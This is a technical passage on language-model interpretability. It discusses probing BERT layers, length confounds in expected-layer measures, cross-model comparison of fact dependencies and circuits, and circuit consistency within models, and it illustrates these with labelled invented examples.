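expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Suppose the four layers of a model add 20, 10, 4 and 0 points, in order, to a part-of-speech probe's score. The probe's expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by the points each layer adds, which is (20 + 20 + 12 + 0)/34, or 1.5. If the layers add 5, 10, 20 and 5 points to a coreference probe's score, its expected layer is 105/40, or 2.6.

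BERT's expected layers followed the same order as the stages of the older software, and each task came at a similar relative depth in both sizes of the model. On individual sentences, however, BERT sometimes determined facts in a different order. In "Paris won the match", for example, a model may need to determine that Paris won something before it can identify "Paris" as a team. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, though the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model.

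Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the result but disputed its interpretation. A label can concern adjacent words or words far apart. For several tasks, including coreference, the expected layer rose as the researchers included examples whose words were farther apart. A task may therefore seem to come late only because its dataset contains many long-distance examples.

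This can reverse an order, as the invented figures below show. In the last row, 90% of the grammatical links in the data are long, 90% of the names are short, and the expected layer is treated as a simple average.

| Examples | Expected layer, grammatical links | Expected layer, names |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Long | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Whole dataset | 5.7 | 4.3 |

When Slobodkin and colleagues compared names spanning three to five tokens with links spanning nine or more in BERT, they found that the links come first at either length, but the names come first in the dataset as a whole. Giving two tasks the same mix of lengths also changed the difference between their expected layers, in one case by 1.24 layers. By varying the mix for each of seven tasks, they could put the tasks in 196 different orders.

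Those 196 orders are only about 4% of the 5,040 conceivable for seven tasks, and some pairs of tasks must keep their order whatever the lengths. The tasks seem to follow a rough sequence across BERT's layers, but a difference of a layer or so between two tasks, or between two models tested on different data, is weak evidence.

Results for newer models are mixed. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) probed 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5 7B, in six languages for a word's identity (that "walked" is a form of "walk") and its inflection (that it is in the past tense). Word identity was easiest to decode in the early layers and became harder with depth. Inflection was linearly decodable at every layer, so it may not make sense to ask at which layer it "happens". An earlier version of the paper reported that the classical sequence, from syntax through meaning to coreference, held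 in BERT, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, but the published abstract doesn't mention that result.

Some models squeeze most of the variation in their middle layers into very few dimensions. Li and Subramani found that steering worked less well in those layers, although the probes stayed accurate. They measured steering by its effect on a probe, so their results don't show how it affects the models' answers.

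### The order in which facts affect the answer

The months study provides the best comparison of this kind across model families. Arora and colleagues repeated most of their experiments on seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters (two each from Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and one from Mistral). Besides months, they tested weekdays and musical notes. They could test hours only in the Llama models, because the other models split numbers into single digits, which would have made the prompts differ in length.

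In all 23 combinations of model and concept, removing the pairwise term for the first two items, which carries the gap, hurt accuracy earlier in the model than removing the three-way term, which carries the answer. Removing either of the other pairwise terms had little or no effect. Changing the gap also shifted the answer most effectively in the middle layers, while changing the answer's own vector worked in later layers.

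In Llama 3.1 8B, the change from one term to the other happens a little over halfway through the layers. Within each model, the answer's structure appears at about the same depth for every concept. It usually appears abruptly, but in the two Gemma models it builds up over several layers. The order still seems to be the same across these models.

The agreement is more interesting than it may look, because the arithmetic would let a model start from any two of the three months:

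C + (B − A) = B + (C − A) = (B + C) − A

If seven models each picked a pair at random, the chance that all seven would pick the same one is 1 in 729. But the models aren't independent, and the prompt puts A and B together ("between January 13 and March 13"), which could lead them to the same choice. Rewording the problem so that A and C are together would show whether the order depends on the wording. If it does, the shared order is specific to this kind of sentence and may not appear in other problems with the same arithmetic.

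The dependency test covers only months in Llama 3.1 8B, but the other six models provide some indirect evidence. To output "July", a model must encode July at the last token by the top layer, and that information can only be in the three-way term. If changing the gap changes the output from "July" to "November", it has almost certainly changed that term in the process.

This reasoning works only because the later fact is also the answer, so it wouldn't apply to two facts in the middle of a longer chain. It also doesn't show where in the six models the encoding changes, or rule out that removing the gap causes general damage.

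In the same study, the vectors for the gap carried over fairly well from one concept to another, but those for the answer often did so only after the researchers rotated one concept's vectors to line up with the other's. They fitted the rotation on 70% of the wordings and tested it on the rest. So even a single model can use different directions for what seems to be the same role in two concepts. Facts may therefore depend on one another in the same order in two models that share no directions, so an experimenter has to compare the effects of edits instead of the vectors.

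### Comparing dependencies between two models

One way to make that comparison is a matrix. For every pair of facts i and j, the experimenter removes i and measures how well j can be read in later layers:

M(i → j) = (aⱼ − aⱼ after removing i) / (aⱼ − chance)

Here aⱼ is a fixed probe's accuracy in reading fact j in the normal run. A value of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the probe does no better than guessing. The experimenter should subtract the damage caused by a matched control edit.

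To compare M(i → j) with M(j → i), both edits must start at the same layer. An earlier edit has more layers in which to affect later computation, so removing Texas at layer 5 and Austin at layer 20 would bias the comparison towards Texas appearing more influential. But if both edits are made at a single layer and Austin hasn't formed by then, removing it changes nothing, and the matrix only reproduces the order in which the facts become decodable. If Austin has already formed, removing Texas may come too late to affect it. Erasing each fact at every layer in the same range, starting before either has formed, is safer. However, any overlap between their directions then distorts the results more, because the edit is repeated at every layer.

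In this invented example, the prompt is "The river that runs through the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the answer is "the Colorado". The table gives the damage in two imaginary models.

| Removed | Measured | Damage in model 1 | Damage in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Capital | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Capital | State | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| State | River | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| River | State | 0.02 | 0.03 |
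| Capital | River | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| River | Capital | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Suppose repeated control edits suggest that only differences of at least 0.20 are meaningful. In model 1, the capital depends on the state, and the river depends on both. In model 2, the capital and the river both depend on the state, but neither depends on the other.

If a study counts only the pairs with a clear direction in both models, the models agree on two out of two. That 100% is misleading because model 2 finds the river without using the capital. If "no clear direction" counts as a possible result, the models agree on two out of three. A study should report both figures.

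The comparison also needs enough facts to make complete agreement by chance unlikely. Two random orders of three facts agree on half the pairs on average, and on all three pairs one time in six. Two random orders of ten facts agree on all 45 pairs about one time in 3.6 million.

The directions of the dependencies are easier to compare across models than their sizes, because removal may work better in one model than in another, and self-repair may hide more of the damage. Self-repair could also explain model 2's missing dependency, if that model normally uses the capital but has a backup route from the state to the river. If replacing Austin with Sacramento changes the answer to "the Sacramento", the model does use the capital.

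Real measurements cover only a small part of such a matrix. Arora and colleagues measured one dependency in one Llama model, and Lindsey and colleagues measured several in one Claude model. The teams of Gurnee and Nanda swapped intermediate facts in Claude and Qwen models and scored the swaps by the final answer. None of these studies measured the same dependency between two internal facts in models from different families, so they don't directly test whether the order is shared.

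### When several explanations fit one network

Even a complete matrix would not show whether one fact affects another directly or through a third. In model 1, removing the state damages the river by 0.75. That effect may run entirely through the capital, or the model may also have a direct route from the state to the river. To find out, the experimenter can remove the state while holding the capital at its normal value. If the damage to the river falls to almost nothing, the effect runs almost entirely through the capital, whereas damage of 0.40, for example, would mean there is another route.

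Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can fit several circuits and one circuit can fit several algorithms. This holds whether researchers start from a proposed algorithm and look for it in the network, or start from the important components and try to interpret them.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Because months repeat every twelve, moving two months forward leads to the same month as moving ten back. A model that stores "two forward" would respond to every swap in the same way as one that stores "ten back", and in both the gap would come before the answer.

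The ambiguity is more serious when it affects which fact comes first. Every U.S. state has exactly one capital, so if an experimenter labels the same prompts once by state and once by capital, the two sets of labels differ only in name. The two probes will be equally accurate at every layer, so neither fact will become decodable before the other. Erasing one label will also erase the other, so the matrix will show each fact depending completely on the other.

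To tell the facts apart, the experimenter needs prompts that involve one without the other. The experimenter could derive the direction for Austin from text about the city that doesn't discuss capitals, and the direction for Texas from text about the state. Another option is the logit lens, which tests for the word "Austin" rather than for any vector that happens to identify the right state. Both methods are imperfect because a model may encode "Austin as the answer" differently from "Austin as a topic".

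### Whether the same circuits recur

Researchers have compared circuits across models more often than they have compared dependencies between facts. Sun and Toneva try to establish whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't alter how it does the task. They then check whether a model's hidden states resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. The score is

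congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is the number of comparisons in which the model's own variant is at least as close. If the own variant wins all 20 comparisons in ten rounds, the score is 1 − |2 − 1| = 0. If it wins ten, the models are indistinguishable by this test and the score is 1.

The first test used transformers programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms and 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

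Sun and Toneva then compared models on the task with Mary and John. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit for this task, and Tigges and colleagues had found that Pythia models of all sizes share a different circuit, though the larger models use more components. Sun and Toneva's scores agree with these findings. They averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, and a score of 0.13 corresponds to telling the models apart in more than 90% of comparisons. However, Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small.

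This result supports studying a small model in place of a large one from the same family, at least on a simple task. Transferring results between families looks riskier. However, models in the same family also share training data and a tokeniser, which could make their hidden states similar for reasons unrelated to the task. A stronger test would include two families known to use the same circuit.

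Two models with different circuits could also have the same order of dependency. Both could detect the repeated name, suppress it, and then copy the other name, but use different kinds of components at each step.

To conclude that two models differ, one needs to know how much circuits vary within a single model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components (attention heads and whole feedforward blocks) that mattered most. They then calculated what share of these also mattered in at least half of the other examples. The median share was 88.6% for these components and 3.9% for individual neurons.

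So the same model can look very consistent or barely consistent on the same task, depending on the level of detail. Consistency also does not make a circuit specific to its task. On average, removing a task's own circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

The circuit found for a task also depends on the discovery method. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either circuit. When two methods were applied to the same task in the same model, the circuits they found had an average overlap of 0.23, which is the overlap between two circuits of 24 components that share nine (9/39). Circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

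If researchers use one method to find a circuit in Llama and another to find one in Qwen, differences between the circuits may come entirely from the methods. If the circuits are similar, they may consist of general-purpose components that appear in every circuit. A comparison between models should use one method throughout and check that circuits for the same task are more alike than circuits for different tasks.

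Most evidence on the effect of random seeds comes from tiny models. The digit-extraction circuit was nearly identical across three seeds. In Sharma and colleagues' subject–verb models, though, a single attention link did the same job in every training run but one, where that job was split across two layers. Blocking the usual link in that run would have made the verb seem independent of the subject.

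### Reasons to expect agreement and difference

The logic of a problem partly constrains the order in which a model can work out facts. A model that finds a capital by looking up the state has to identify the state first, whatever its architecture. Language models also learn from large amounts of similar text, which contains the same facts and the same ways of asking about them. Both the logic and the similar text would make different models more likely to share an order, and the months experiments are consistent with this.

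If a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas, its answer, Austin, must depend on Texas. But a model may also go directly from Dallas to Austin, as Claude 3.5 Haiku partly does. Which answers a model can recall directly depends on its size and training data, so two models could show different dependencies on one prompt and the same dependencies on another.

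Depth can matter too, since a model may find an intermediate fact in a layer too late to use it. A model with fewer layers might have to run both steps in parallel or rely on recall more often.

Models also differ in where they read a fact from. In Ma and Rui's couplets, Gemma 3 27B used the copy of the rhyme at the line break, while Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B read it from the last word of the first line. An experimenter who edited only the line break would have concluded that the second line depends on the rhyme only in Gemma. The order of the facts was probably the same in all three models, and only the position differed.

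Researchers could test these explanations. If direct recall is the main source of disagreement, the capital should depend least on the state for cities that often appear in text beside their capital, and models should agree most on obscure towns, for which they cannot recall the capital directly. If the disagreement is just as large for obscure towns, the models probably differ in how they carry out the steps.
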